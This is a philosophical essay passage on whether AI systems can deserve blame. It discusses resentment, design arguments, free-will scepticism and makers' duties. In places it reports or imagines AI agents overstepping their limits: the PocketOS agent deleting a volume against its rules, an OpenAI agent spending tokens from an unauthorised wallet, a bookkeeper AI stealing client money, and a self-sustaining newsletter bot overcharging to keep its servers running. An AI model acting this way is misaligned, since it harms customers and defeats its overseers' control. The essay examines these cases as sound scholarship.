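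Cogley argues that such a robot would deserve blame. When we blame someone, we mark an act as wrong and tell the wrongdoer so, hoping they will admit it. Blaming the robot therefore makes sense if it can do wrong and acknowledge it. He accepts that, strictly speaking, we may be unable to punish something we cannot harm, so he uses the term "punishment*" for treatment such as disabling a robot to condemn what it did.

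Cogley thinks the usual reasons for punishing people would also be reasons for doing this. Punishment may deter others, restore trust, express condemnation or teach the offender not to do it again. People may need the pain of guilt to learn, but Cogley thinks it is an advantage if a robot can learn without it. If the only reason left is a wish to see the offender hurt, he thinks we should question that wish.

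These are reasons to do something to the robot, but they don't show that the robot deserves it. Dog owners train their dogs without thinking them guilty, and a crowd can condemn a dictator by pulling down his statue. AI developers already train models with scores they call "rewards", which can change what a model does whether or not the model deserved them. Cogley also admits that designers could make a robot correct itself as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong, which would remove the need to punish it. Correcting a robot this way seems more like repairing it than like giving a war criminal what he deserves.

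Cogley's argument about blame is harder to dismiss, because his robot has to recognise moral considerations and acknowledge its faults. But he may be wrong about why guilt hurts. The grieving relative need not be sadistic to want more than an assurance that the robot has updated itself. She may want the robot that killed her brother to grasp what it did. People find this painful because they care about the person they harmed. If a machine could care without feeling anything, as Semler suggests, machine guilt might be enough, but if it couldn't, Véliz would be right that punishing robots is "mere staging". Cogley's argument does not cover present systems, since he limits it to robots he says are a long way off.

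### Resentment and the demand for goodwill

The argument from punishment depends on a link between responsibility and sanctions, but people also hold one another responsible in ordinary life, where nobody is likely to be punished. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) began with these ordinary cases and pointed out how much we mind whether other people's actions show us goodwill or contempt. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of malice, but I will resent the malice much more. Strawson called resentment, gratitude and forgiveness reactive attitudes, which respond to the attitudes that other people show us.

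Strawson distinguished two kinds of plea that can soften resentment. Some, such as "He didn't know" and "He was pushed", excuse the act. They suggest that the injury did not show ill will, but we could still resent the person on another occasion. Others, such as "He's only a child", exempt the person from some or all of our usual demands. Strawson thought that we then take an "objective attitude", seeing the person mainly as someone to manage, treat or train. According to the Open University's notes on the lecture, we do not see someone as a morally responsible agent if this attitude is appropriate to them.

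Both kinds of plea can be made for the PocketOS agent. "It thought the volume was only for testing" is an excuse, but it leaves room for blame because the agent had not checked. "It's only a program" is an exemption. An engineer who reads the logs to find out which guardrail failed takes the objective attitude, whereas Crane's talk of a confession treats the agent more like an employee.

Strawson does not say in his lecture that only conscious beings can be responsible. But if goodwill means really caring about others, and caring requires feeling, an unconscious machine could show neither goodwill nor ill will. It also could not feel guilt, which is how a person recognises that someone else's resentment is fair. Asking for forgiveness raises a similar problem, because in Strawson's account it involves admitting that others could properly resent the attitude one showed, and giving up that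 attitude. The PocketOS agent admitted in words that it had broken its rules, but the exchange did not change the underlying model, so another agent running on Opus 4.6 the next day would have had the same tendencies.

People sometimes hold machines to account anyway. Cogley describes a 2012 experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues in which participants had to find seven items in a room while a robot called Robovie kept count. They always found at least seven, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Many were visibly annoyed and argued with it. Afterwards, 65 per cent said that Robovie was at least somewhat accountable, while none said that of a vending machine. The experimenters were secretly controlling the robot, though 71 per cent of the participants thought it was acting on its own. The experiment shows that people readily blame a machine that talks to them, even when someone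 else made the decision they object to.

If such reactions become common, we will also have to decide what to do about them. Behdadi and Munthe suggest asking how far to include AI systems in practices that normally assume moral agency, instead of debating whether they are really moral agents. Véliz finds this unsatisfying because, if an AI system is not a moral agent, someone else has to take responsibility for what it does. She is right about blame, which is unfair or empty if it has the wrong target. Behdadi and Munthe's proposal works better for milder practices. After an incident, a company could ask an AI agent to explain its actions and compare the explanation with the logs, without deciding whether anyone should resent the agent.

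Semler accepts that the case for unconscious moral agents will not convince philosophers who, like Strawson, put emotions at the centre of responsibility. They disagree with Semler about what responsibility is, so better evidence about machines would not resolve the disagreement.

### Companies and their conscious members

Companies seem to be a counterexample to all these arguments. A company has no feelings of its own, but courts fine companies and customers resent them. If a company can be responsible, perhaps an unconscious AI can be too. Semler does not rely on this comparison, and points out that a company may be a moral agent because it contains conscious people.

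Suppose a chemical company poisons a river, and a court fines it 12 years later, after everyone who worked there at the time has left. The new directors have no reason to feel guilty, but the fine still seems fair. This suggests a sanction can be justified even if no guilty person suffers. But the fine may be justified only as liability, because it pays for the clean-up and gives other companies a reason to be careful.

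The people who used to fish in the river may want the company to understand what it destroyed and to admit that this was wrong. A director who visits them can do that on the company's behalf, even though she had no part in the poisoning, because she knows what it is like to lose something.

Suppose software replaced everyone in the company. A court could still take its money, and if the software aimed at profit, it would probably become more careful. So the company's human members do not explain why fines change its behaviour. But if nobody in the company could feel anything, it is much less obvious that its apology would mean anything, or that the fine would be more than a way to control it. People who think the automated company would still deserve its fine accept that something can deserve punishment without feeling it. For everyone else, ordinary companies can deserve punishment only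 because their members are conscious, so comparing an unconscious AI to a company does not support blaming the AI.

### If AI is conscious, and if it is not

As of 2026, experts disagree about whether AI systems are or could be conscious, and there is no accepted test. Some think consciousness depends on how a system processes information, so that the right kind of program could have it. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), thought the language models of the time probably were not conscious but their successors might be before long. Others, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth, think consciousness probably depends on being alive. Véliz also suspects that it requires a body, because our feelings involve physical reactions such as a racing heart. A model's statements about its own feelings are poor evidence, because it learned to write from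 people who have feelings and its developers train it in how to describe itself.

If present AI systems feel nothing, then on Véliz's view none of them is to blame for anything, however well it reasons. A client whose private letters an agent copied would be like someone hurt in an accident, provided the people involved had taken proper care. If present systems do feel pleasure and pain, they may still be moral patients but not moral agents, as dogs are. A developer might then need to justify treatment that made them suffer.

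Véliz allows that robots might one day have desires and values of their own, but thinks these would come from sentience rather than intelligence. If she is right, an AI that felt nothing could not be independent. It might behave as if it had a will of its own, but its goals would not matter to it. People could stop it from doing harm, as they would contain a dangerous animal, but they could not fairly resent it. If Semler is right instead, the same AI could be responsible as long as it understood and responded to moral reasons.

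An independent AI that felt pleasure and pain, cared about others and felt guilt when it harmed them would satisfy Véliz and Himma on consciousness, and Sparrow would accept that it could be punished. The case is more difficult if the AI apologises convincingly but nobody can tell whether it feels anything. People could still restrict it if it is dangerous, because that does not depend on whether it deserves blame. Making it suffer as a punishment would be harder to justify, because the attempt would fail if it feels nothing, and otherwise people could be hurting a being without knowing whether its guilt was real.

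## Whether being designed by others rules out responsibility

An AI that felt guilt and cared about others would still have gotten its feelings and values from the people who made it. According to the design argument, it would therefore not be responsible for acting on them, however closely it resembled a person in other ways.

### Hakli and Mäkelä's argument

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) argue that a robot with every ability a moral agent needs might still not be responsible, because of how it came to have its abilities and values. The robot they imagine is conscious, has emotions, and can reflect on its values and keep the ones it finds best supported. They grant it all this because the usual argument against responsible robots is that they lack some ability, such as emotion, and engineers can reply that they will build it into the next generation.

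They rely on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) about two colleagues, Ann and Beth. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that many other things matter more to her. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out which values make Ann so productive, and brainwashers to give Beth those values and remove any that compete with them. Beth knows nothing about this. She now loves her long hours and, on reflection, approves of her new life as fully as Ann approves of hers.

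Mele concluded that Ann is autonomous, meaning that she governs herself, and that Beth is not. Since their minds are now alike in every relevant way, the difference must lie in their pasts. Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots:

1. An agent is responsible only if it is autonomous, at least to some degree.
2. An agent is not autonomous in acting on a compelled value, which is one that it cannot shed or greatly weaken, unless it arranged this itself.
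3. Every robot needs some goals from its makers, because without any it would do nothing, not even learn.
4. The robot cannot shed these goals.
5. The goals are therefore compelled, and the robot is not responsible for acts that stem from them.

The third step is meant to cover robots that learn. Such a robot may surprise its designers, but what it learns depends on the score they built it to maximise. Unlike Beth, the robot had no earlier values for anyone to remove, but that doesn't matter either. Mele imagined a devil who creates an agent with its values already fixed, and he counted those values as compelled too.

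In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä extend the argument to people and robots working together. Some philosophers have proposed that such a team forms a group agent, in which the robot carries part of the responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that if a robot cannot be a moral agent, it cannot be partly responsible either.

An obvious objection is that people don't choose their genes or their upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that they object only to the kind of determination that robots undergo. But they also accept Mele's view that compulsion need not come from an agent, which makes that kind hard to distinguish from the kind people undergo. Most parents have an evolved attachment to their children that they couldn't shed if they tried. A father who lies to the police to protect his son acts on that attachment, and we still hold him responsible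 for the lie.

The ability to shed values may be a better criterion. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he begins to doubt his work, gives up nearly everything he believed and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could do the same. A present language model can argue against its own values in a conversation, but it normally can't retrain itself, so its values may well count as compelled. An independent AI could revise its goals, and the fourth step would then fail for any goal it could really give up.

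The third step also fits some machines better than others. A robot that keeps learning may go on pursuing its score. A language model's developer uses scores during training, but the finished model does not normally receive them, so nobody can infer its goals from those scores alone.

### From designed agents to ordinary people

Hakli and Mäkelä want to excuse the robot without excusing everyone else. Two well-known arguments suggest that this may be impossible if determinism is true.

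Mele presented one of them in *Free Will and Luck* (2006). A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of her deterministic universe and its laws, so she can work out which zygote, or fertilised egg, will grow into a man who brings the event about. She assembles that zygote, and it becomes Ernie. Thirty years later Ernie thinks the matter over rationally, judges that he should act, and does what Diana planned. He doesn't seem to be responsible. But in a deterministic universe, earlier causes also fix what every ordinary zygote will grow up to do, and it is hard to see why it matters that nobody planned it. If it doesn't matter, nobody in such a universe is responsible. Mele takes no side between compatibilists and their opponents, and offered this as a challenge compatibilists have to answer.

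Derk Pereboom's argument in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) moves from design to ordinary life in smaller steps. In each of four cases, Professor Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. He has no irresistible urge, he approves of the desire he acts on, and he is generally able to follow moral reasons. Only the cause of his selfish reasoning changes:

1. Neuroscientists control his reasoning directly at the time.
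2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly in such situations.
3. His family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. He had a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible in the first case. He then argues that no change from one case to the next could make Plum responsible. For example, it can't matter whether the programming happened a few seconds before the murder or forty years before. He thinks the best explanation of Plum's lack of responsibility is that factors beyond Plum's control determined what he did, which is true in all four cases. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either, and that if determinism is true, neither are we.

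### Accepting that a designed agent can be responsible

A compatibilist can resist these arguments by holding that the designed agent is responsible. Michael McKenna calls this a hard-line reply. Frankfurt gave one when he wrote that what counts is "what we are", not how we came to be that way. Nobody chooses the causes that form them, so he saw no paradox in a manipulator creating a morally free agent. Gary Watson similarly doubted that being determined by a designer threatens freedom any more than being determined by nature does. If they are right, a robot with all the abilities Hakli and Mäkelä grant it would be responsible.

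The reply seems to imply that Beth is responsible for her new way of life the morning after the brainwashers have finished, although the dean chose it for her and she would have hated the idea a day earlier. John Martin Fischer avoids this implication by treating the manipulation of an existing person differently from the creation of a new one. He thinks manipulation excuses a person when it replaces a mechanism that was already the person's own. Diana replaces nothing, because there was no Ernie before she made him, so Ernie can be responsible.

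Mele, on whom Hakli and Mäkelä rely, also says that compatibilists should regard Ernie as free and responsible. He reaches a different verdict on the devil's creature, which cannot shed the values it was made with, whereas Ernie has ideal self-control. If this difference explains his two verdicts, an agent is excused when it cannot change its values, whether or not someone designed them.

Under Fischer's distinction, a developer that trains a model from scratch would be like Diana. Suppose a fraudster takes a model that reliably refuses to write scam letters and retrains it until it writes them willingly. If the refusals expressed values of the model's own, the fraudster did to it roughly what the dean did to Beth. Oddly, the retrained model would then have an excuse that a model trained from the start to write scam letters would lack.

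### Finding a difference between design and upbringing

Others accept that Ernie and Plum are not responsible, and try to explain why ordinary people are. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias do so in *Defeating Manipulation Arguments* (2017) with the idea of a causal source, which is the earlier contributing factor that most reliably goes together with an act when circumstances vary. If a woman decides to lend her brother money, her own deliberation is usually the causal source, because she would have kept the money if she had decided against the loan, while a somewhat different childhood would often have led to the same loan. In Ernie's case, Diana would have built a different zygote to get the same result if circumstances had been different, so she, rather than his deliberation, is the causal source of what he does.

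Gudmunsen adopts this idea with one change. Hannah Tierney and David Glick had objected that a distracted driver can be to blame for a crash even if a pothole turns out to be its causal source. Gudmunsen therefore says that the causal source of what someone does can undermine their autonomy only if that source is another agent, rather than evolution or chance.

This separates designed agents from ordinary people, but it has a consequence that is hard to believe. Mele pointed out that an electrical field might change Beth's values exactly as the brainwashers did, and Gudmunsen accepts that she would then still be autonomous. If the dean is behind the change, Beth has someone to resent, but she would have no more control over her new values if an electrical field had caused the change.

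Gudmunsen concludes in the thesis that designers are the causal source of most of what present AI systems do, so none of these systems is responsible. The PocketOS deletion doesn't fit this conclusion neatly, because Anthropic had made Opus 4.6 more careful about destructive commands, and we have no reason to think it would have adjusted the training to ensure the deletion. On Deery and Nahmias's test, Anthropic looks like the source of the model's caution but not of its lapses. The model could then be a candidate for blame when it misbehaves but not for praise when it behaves well. Gudmunsen can answer that general responsibility depends on a large enough share of an agent's acts, not on a few lapses.

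In *Designing responsible agents* (2025), Gudmunsen argues that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility, but that some theories constrain their designers much more than others. The replies above suggest why. If Frankfurt is right, designers need only build an agent with the right abilities. If Fischer is right, they must also avoid replacing values that are already the agent's own. Gudmunsen's thesis sets the most demanding condition, which is that the designers must not be the main explanation of what the agent does. Picking its desires at random from a list would not be enough, because the designers would have written the list. Gudmunsen prefers to let artificial agents evolve with as little interference as possible.

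### Why a company might be different

In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) defends a version of the design argument that excuses machines but not companies. He distinguishes the options open to an agent from its ability to choose among them. Suppose a gangster secretly makes sure that his nephew can only do things that hurt a rival. The nephew can still be responsible if he wants to hurt the rival. But if the gangster has tampered with the nephew's mind so that he can't conceive of sparing the rival, the choice is not the nephew's own. Courtenage thinks design affects a machine in the same way, because it fixes the beliefs and desires on which the machine bases its choices.

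People design companies too, and a company's founding documents set its purpose. But a company also has members whose wills its founders did not design. A board can adopt an environmental policy that the founders would have rejected, because its directors have come to care about the environment. A machine's users and developers can also change it, but Courtenage regards them as outsiders because they are not part of the machine when it chooses. This difference challenges List's comparison between AI systems and companies. Hakli and Mäkelä draw the opposite conclusion from a company's members, arguing that they control the company so thoroughly that it would be unfair to hold it responsible in its own right.

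Courtenage argues that a machine that rewrites its own code would still be manipulated, because it would use its original design to judge which changes to make. Acting on random choices would not free it either, since its design would have caused it to do so.

But people also judge their upbringing by standards they learned from it. In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), Galen Strawson turned this into an argument about everyone. To be truly responsible for what you do, he argued, you must be responsible for the character you act from. To be responsible for your character, you must have chosen it. But you would have made that choice from an earlier character, which you would also have to have chosen, and so on without end. If this regress excuses machines, it is hard to see why it doesn't also excuse the directors.

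Courtenage allows one exception. A robot might start with only a very general goal, such as making people happy by being happy itself, and have to work out what that involves. Its design might then be weak enough to leave room for responsibility, though he doesn't say how weak it would have to be. A general-purpose language model is closer to this exception than his main example, a program that classifies faces.

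### Moral deference

Gudmunsen also worries that an AI system might respond well to moral reasons only by relying on other people's judgement. The philosopher Alison Hills gives a human example. Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Philosophers call this moral deference, and many think something is wrong with it even if the friend is right.

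Gudmunsen imagines a Moral Decision Machine with a vast database of human decisions, each stored with the facts of the situation. The machine gathers the facts of its own situation, finds the closest match and does what the person in that record did. Suppose it has to negotiate with a hostage-taker. It starts cautiously, because the negotiator in the closest match was cautious and the hostage-taker surrendered. When this hostage-taker refuses to surrender, the situation matches a different record, in which the negotiator was aggressive, so the machine prepares to storm the building.

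Gudmunsen argues that the machine, though it may be erratic, responds to moral reasons about as well as people do, since it copies people who were responding to them. Gudmunsen still thinks it is not responsible, because it always defers. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with deference, and Gudmunsen thinks only one of their explanations counts against the machine. Some say the problem is that it is hard to know whom to trust, but Gudmunsen thinks a machine with no moral judgement of its own has good reason to trust people. Hills says that someone who defers lacks moral understanding, and Gudmunsen replies that the machine has it because it responds to moral reasons. Others, including Andreas Mogensen, say that beliefs taken from someone else don't express who we are. Gudmunsen accepts this explanation and concludes that the machine is not autonomous.

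The reply to Hills is too quick, because Gudmunsen also grants that the machine might be unable to identify or understand the reasons it acts on. For Hills, this is what is wrong with deference, so the machine might lack understanding as well as autonomy.

Gudmunsen suggests that many real systems also defer, including those that learn from human feedback, and treats models trained on human writing as a possible borderline case. But learning from others does not show that a system merely defers, because children learn from others too. The test is whether the learner can later correct what it was taught. A new care worker may follow her care home's rule of telling relatives everything, then stop when she notices that it betrays a resident's confidence. If a model found a similar conflict between two things its trainers had rewarded, and settled it for a reason that it also followed in unfamiliar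 cases, it would be doing more than deferring.

### Claude's constitution as an example of designed character

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training them. Few parents have written down the character they want their child to have in as much detail. According to Rozenshtein's *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (2026), the document is more than 20,000 words long and ranks those whom Claude serves, with Anthropic first, then the businesses that build on Claude, then users. Anthropic warns that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

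Anthropic says that everyone's character comes from somewhere. It hopes that Claude's actions will at least be a coherent and rational expression of who Claude is, and one that Claude endorses. This resembles the hard-line reply, especially Frankfurt's version, because it makes freedom depend on how an agent's actions fit its character and not on who formed that character.

The remark is true, but Beth's new character came from somewhere too, and she also endorses it. Claude's endorsement is weak evidence that its values are its own, since training on the document helped produce that endorsement. For a similar reason, Anthropic does not treat Claude's agreement as strong evidence that the company got the document right.

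Courtenage compares design to covert manipulation, but Claude's design was not covert. The dean acted on Beth in secret, whereas Anthropic published its intentions in a document written mainly for Claude. A model that has learned from the document can describe and criticise the values its makers chose. The difficulty that Hakli and Mäkelä raise remains, because knowing where a value came from does not give the model the power to change it.

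### Libertarians and sceptics

Libertarians about free will would find the hard-line reply inadequate, because they think a responsible agent must be the ultimate source of its actions. In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), Robert Kane argues that agents become ultimate sources through choices that earlier causes did not determine and that help form their character. He imagines a businesswoman who is on her way to an important meeting when she sees someone being attacked. She wants both to help and to get to her meeting, and nothing determines in advance which she will choose. Either way, she acts for her own reasons and becomes a little more the kind of person who acts on those reasons.

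The random numbers that a language model often uses to pick the next piece of text do not provide the kind of indeterminism Kane requires. Most programs calculate these numbers from a starting value, so earlier causes still determine them. Even truly random numbers would only determine which words are chosen, not settle a struggle between two commitments that the model had helped to form. Present AI systems therefore almost certainly fail Kane's test. He places the indeterminism in ordinary physical processes in the brain, so his theory gives no obvious reason why a future machine could not pass. Other libertarians, such as Roderick Chisholm, hold that a person causes an act directly, without earlier events causing them to do so. They would need a reason to think that a machine had this power, and nobody has suggested how an engineer could build it.

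Pereboom is a sceptic about free will, so on his view neither the designed robot nor its designer deserves blame. An independent AI that had rewritten all its goals would not deserve it either. A responsibility gap is then not unique to machines, because on his view nobody deserves blame for ordinary crimes.

Sceptics still support preventing harm. Pereboom compares dangerous offenders to carriers of a serious infectious disease. We may quarantine carriers to protect others, even though they have done nothing to deserve it. But we must not restrict them more than necessary, and we should try to make them well. Gregg Caruso develops the comparison in *Rejecting Retributivism* (2021) and also stresses removing the social conditions that lead to crime. Pereboom also keeps a mild form of blame, in which we confront a wrongdoer to protect people, repair relationships and help the wrongdoer improve.

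In the PocketOS case, a sceptic could say that Railway should delay deletions, Anysphere should fix its guardrails and Anthropic should retrain the model, because these steps would protect other customers. The sceptic could also ask the companies to admit their mistakes and make amends to the car-rental businesses. Crane could be angry with all of them, and perhaps with the agent, but on this view none of them would deserve to suffer for what happened.

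## What an independent AI with a human-like will would change

The PocketOS agent had four companies behind it and, as far as anyone can tell, no will of its own. An independent AI would differ in both respects, but another AI could differ in only one. It could set and revise its own goals while a firm still controlled it, or it could lose its principal without gaining a will. That makes four cases, and imagining a theft in each helps show which difference matters.

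### Four thefts

An agent under a firm's control has already committed a minor theft. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an OpenAI research model that was updating a cryptocurrency trading app on 26 June 2026 and needed tokens to pay the fees on a test network. When it failed to get free tokens, it spent some from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens had little real-world value, and the model had no use for them beyond its task. OpenAI is responsible for the spending because it was running its own model, just as Anthropic is responsible for the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

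As an example of an ownerless system, *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes a hypothetical newsletter run by software that collects articles from the web, emails them to subscribers and handles the payments. If the record of who owned it disappeared, the newsletter would carry on as before. Suppose the owner has died, income is falling, and the software starts charging people who cancelled years ago, because this keeps its servers running.

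The owner may deserve blame for leaving the software with no way to stop. Death doesn't remove that blame, just as a drunk driver who dies in his own crash is still to blame for it. But the owner can no longer explain or apologise, and the subscribers may never learn who it was. This differs from Matthias's gap because somebody was at fault but can't be reached. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) predicts that such cases will become common, since owners die and some will hide behind anonymous companies.

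*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes between agents that outlive or become detached from their principal and agents that someone sets up to act for themselves. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Fagan discusses, worried that people would give up ownership of an AI so that they could use its services without paying tax on them. Giving up ownership would not end their responsibility. A man who releases the handbrake of an empty car on a hill is to blame for what it hits, even if he signed the car away a minute earlier. Cowen also suggested that nobody owns an agent that another agent created without instructions. Even so, people who release an agent knowing that it might create others can be to blame for what those others steal.

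Being unable to trace the owner gives us no reason to think the newsletter software deserves blame, because what it deserves cannot depend on how well its late owner kept records. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, writes that responsibility can easily expand to include AI agents where tracing it becomes impractical. At most, that might be a convenient rule for deciding whose funds to seize.

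The other two cases involve a hypothetical AI with a human-like will that keeps the books at an accountancy firm. It has plans and friendships, understands why stealing is wrong, and can change its mind about what matters to it. In the first case, the firm decides what work the AI does and can retrain it or switch it off. The AI takes £40,000 from a client's account to pay for a private project, a history of the town where its servers are. In the second case, the firm released the AI two years earlier. The AI now rents its own servers, finds its own clients and answers to no one. It takes the same sum from a client for the same purpose.

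If the bookkeeper could recognise and act on moral reasons while it worked for the firm, it could still do so after its release. The release mainly changes who else has to answer for the theft. Porter explores this question with a human example, in which a landlord tells his lawyer to evict a poor tenant, who will become homeless. Frances Kamm holds that the landlord is fully responsible for the consequences. Jeff McMahan objects that the lawyer's duty to her client may not outweigh the reason not to evict the tenant, and that she could resign.

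Porter sides with McMahan and concludes that a delegate can share responsibility with its principal in two kinds of case:

1. The delegate carries out a task that it knows to be wrong and is free to refuse.
2. The delegate deliberately goes beyond what the principal asked it to do.

The AI bookkeeper stole without being asked to, so it would share responsibility with the firm. If the firm had ordered the theft, the AI would share the blame only if it could have refused. A firm that retrains any AI that disobeys leaves it little freedom to refuse, so the AI could plead duress, like a cashier who empties the till at gunpoint. Porter thinks that an AI acting as a delegate would never bear the responsibility alone. But the bookkeeper could be solely responsible once the firm has released it, because it would no longer be anyone's delegate.

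Blaming one's own property has an ugly precedent. Leibo and colleagues note that legal systems treated escaped slaves as quasi-persons to assign responsibility for what they did. A firm that owned an AI bookkeeper with a human-like will and let it take the blame would be doing something similar.

### How the verdicts compare

In the table, "people" means whichever makers, owners or operators were at fault. The bookkeeper is free from duress in both of its cases.

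| View | Present agent under a firm (wallet) | Ownerless system (newsletter) | Willed AI under a firm (bookkeeper) | Independent AI (released bookkeeper) | What changes the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | People | People | People; for Porter, the AI too | People; for Porter, perhaps the AI alone | For Porter, both properties; otherwise neither |
| Responsibility gap | Nobody, if no one could foresee or control it | Nobody, more often | Nobody, unless the AI can suffer | Nobody, unless the AI can suffer | A will, if the AI can also suffer |
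| Compatibilist | People | People | The AI, and people for their part | The AI, and people for their part | A will |
| Consciousness required | People | People | The AI, if it is conscious | The AI, if it is conscious | A will, together with consciousness |
| Design argument accepted | People | People | People, if the firm fixes the AI's values | The AI, for values it could have given up | Both properties |
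| Scepticism about free will | Nobody deserves blame | Nobody deserves blame | Nobody deserves blame | Nobody deserves blame | Nothing |

Losing a principal changes little by itself. The wallet and newsletter cases get the same verdict on almost every view, although responsibility gaps become more likely when nobody is watching the system. Having a will matters much more because, on several views, it makes the AI a new candidate for blame.

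An independent AI with a human-like will would also weaken one of the main arguments for blaming only people. Bryson's point that people determine a robot's goals would not apply to goals the AI adopted for itself. Anyone who still wanted to blame only people would need another argument, such as that the AI isn't conscious or that its design excuses it.

On Sparrow's view, the hardest cases lie between present systems and human-like ones, where a machine is too independent for its commander to be responsible for its actions but can't suffer, and so can't be punished. The bookkeeper might therefore be responsible for its own actions in cases where a less developed AI would leave no one responsible.

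For anyone who accepts the design argument, the firm's control matters as well as the AI's will. Suppose the firm restores the AI bookkeeper's original values every month. The AI could question those values but never get rid of them permanently, so Hakli and Mäkelä would excuse it for acting on them. If the firm gave up this control, the AI would have the chance to abandon those values and would be responsible if it kept them.

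### What the makers still answer for

Even if the released bookkeeper is to blame for the theft, its makers chose to create it, gave it its first values and released it. Sparrow's comparison of makers to the parents of grown children only partly fits. We excuse parents partly because a grown child has had years to question what they taught him, and partly because they had little say over his temperament. Makers have more say, since they can test an AI in thousands of simulated situations, change what they don't like and decide not to release it.

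Parents can also share the blame for what their adult children do. A couple who trained their son to pick pockets would still be partly to blame for his thefts when he was thirty, but less so if he had lived honestly for ten years and then gone back to stealing for his own reasons. Similarly, the makers' share of the blame should shrink as the AI comes to act on values they did not give it.

Makers may also have duties to the AI. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) argues that the creators of a human-like AI would probably owe it more than they owe a human stranger, and compares this to what parents owe a child. If the firm released the bookkeeper without any money and it stole to keep its servers running, the firm would deserve some of the blame, like parents who turned a teenager out of the house with nothing.

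An escaped tiger is a better comparison for the newsletter. The keeper has to answer for what the tiger does because the tiger cannot. In England and Wales, the Animals Act 1971 generally makes the keeper of a dangerous species liable for the damage it causes, even if the keeper was careful. Someone who loses or abandons the animal remains its keeper until another person takes over. If an earthquake broke open a well-built cage, the keeper might still be liable for the damage, but we wouldn't blame her.

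*Causation in the Law* (1959), by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, explains that courts usually stop tracing a harm back when they reach another person's free, deliberate and informed act. If a shop sells someone a kitchen knife and he kills his neighbour with it, the shop did not cause the death in the legal sense. The AI bookkeeper's theft could break the chain of responsibility in this way, because the AI acted freely and knew what it was doing. The newsletter's charges could not, because no free act came between the owner's decisions and the subscribers' losses.

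A free act does not always break the chain of causation between someone else's carelessness and the harm. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders had escaped from supervision on an island at night and damaged a yacht. Britain's highest court held that, although they had acted freely, the Home Office could be liable if its officers had been careless, because the supervision should have prevented this kind of damage. Similarly, a maker that saw the AI bookkeeper steal in tests and released it anyway would be to blame for exposing clients to a known thief, which is a different wrong from stealing their money. A maker whose careful tests found nothing, and whose AI first stole after ten years of honest work, would bear little blame.

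### Whether anyone should create such an AI

Makers might also do wrong by creating the AI at all, even if it never harmed anyone. In the *Journal of Philosophy of Life*, Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, argues that a human-like artificial agent could be responsible but that nobody should build one to fight. His argument is a dilemma:

1. A machine should decide for itself whom to kill only if it can be morally responsible.
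2. To be responsible, it must be very like a human being. It needs values that it can reflect on, empathy, a sense of what it could lose, and enough understanding of blame to blame others.
3. If it lacks these abilities, it should not make such decisions without human control.
4. If it has them, creating it solely for war would be cruel.
5. Therefore nobody should build machines to make these decisions in war.

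Zárdai allows an exception to the third step for simple machines that their operators fully understand. To show why feelings matter, he describes a child in Afghanistan whom local people sent to watch an American patrol while she tended livestock. The soldiers could have treated her as a combatant for gathering information, but they held their fire and dispersed. Zárdai thinks compassion probably played a part. He assumes that a machine with all the other abilities on his list would also be conscious, so it would suffer in war as people do. Unlike most soldiers, it would have no life outside the army.

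The fourth step applies only to AI created solely for war. Zárdai leaves open whether people could make an AI that led a full life and served in the army for part of it. His argument therefore doesn't rule out the bookkeeper, which can choose its own work.

Pruss (2026), in *We should not make human-like AI*, would rule out making such an AI. He argues that we make artefacts to serve our purposes, and that making a person for a purpose treats that person as a mere means, even if the purpose is for the AI to live its own free life. That seems too strict, because a couple may have a second child partly to give the first company, and they do the child no wrong if they also love it for its own sake.

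His other objections are harder to answer. We could not reliably protect AI persons from people who wanted to enslave them. Training involves a lot of negative feedback, and we don't know how unpleasant that might be. If AI persons were cheap to maintain, future generations might have a duty to keep them running indefinitely.

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Schwitzgebel and Garza set conditions for creating such an AI instead of forbidding it. The AI should appreciate its own worth and have time to explore other values and perhaps reject the ones it started with. They also advise against creating any AI whose moral status would be unclear. Giving it full rights could lead us to let five people die in a fire to save six robots that felt nothing, while withholding those rights could mean enslaving a being that deserved them.

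Schwitzgebel and Garza use two imaginary spacecraft to argue for letting an AI explore its values. Sun Probe comes into existence wanting to plunge into the Sun for science, and three days later it does so with joy. Second Probe begins as a robot child, goes to school, considers other ways of living and eventually chooses the same mission. By then the two may differ only in their memories, but Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe is more fully responsible for its choice. Zárdai, however, holds that an agent doesn't need a human-like childhood to be responsible, as long as it reasons and decides as people do. If Schwitzgebel and Garza are right, makers who want an AI to be responsible for what it does have to give it time to grow up as well as the right abilities.

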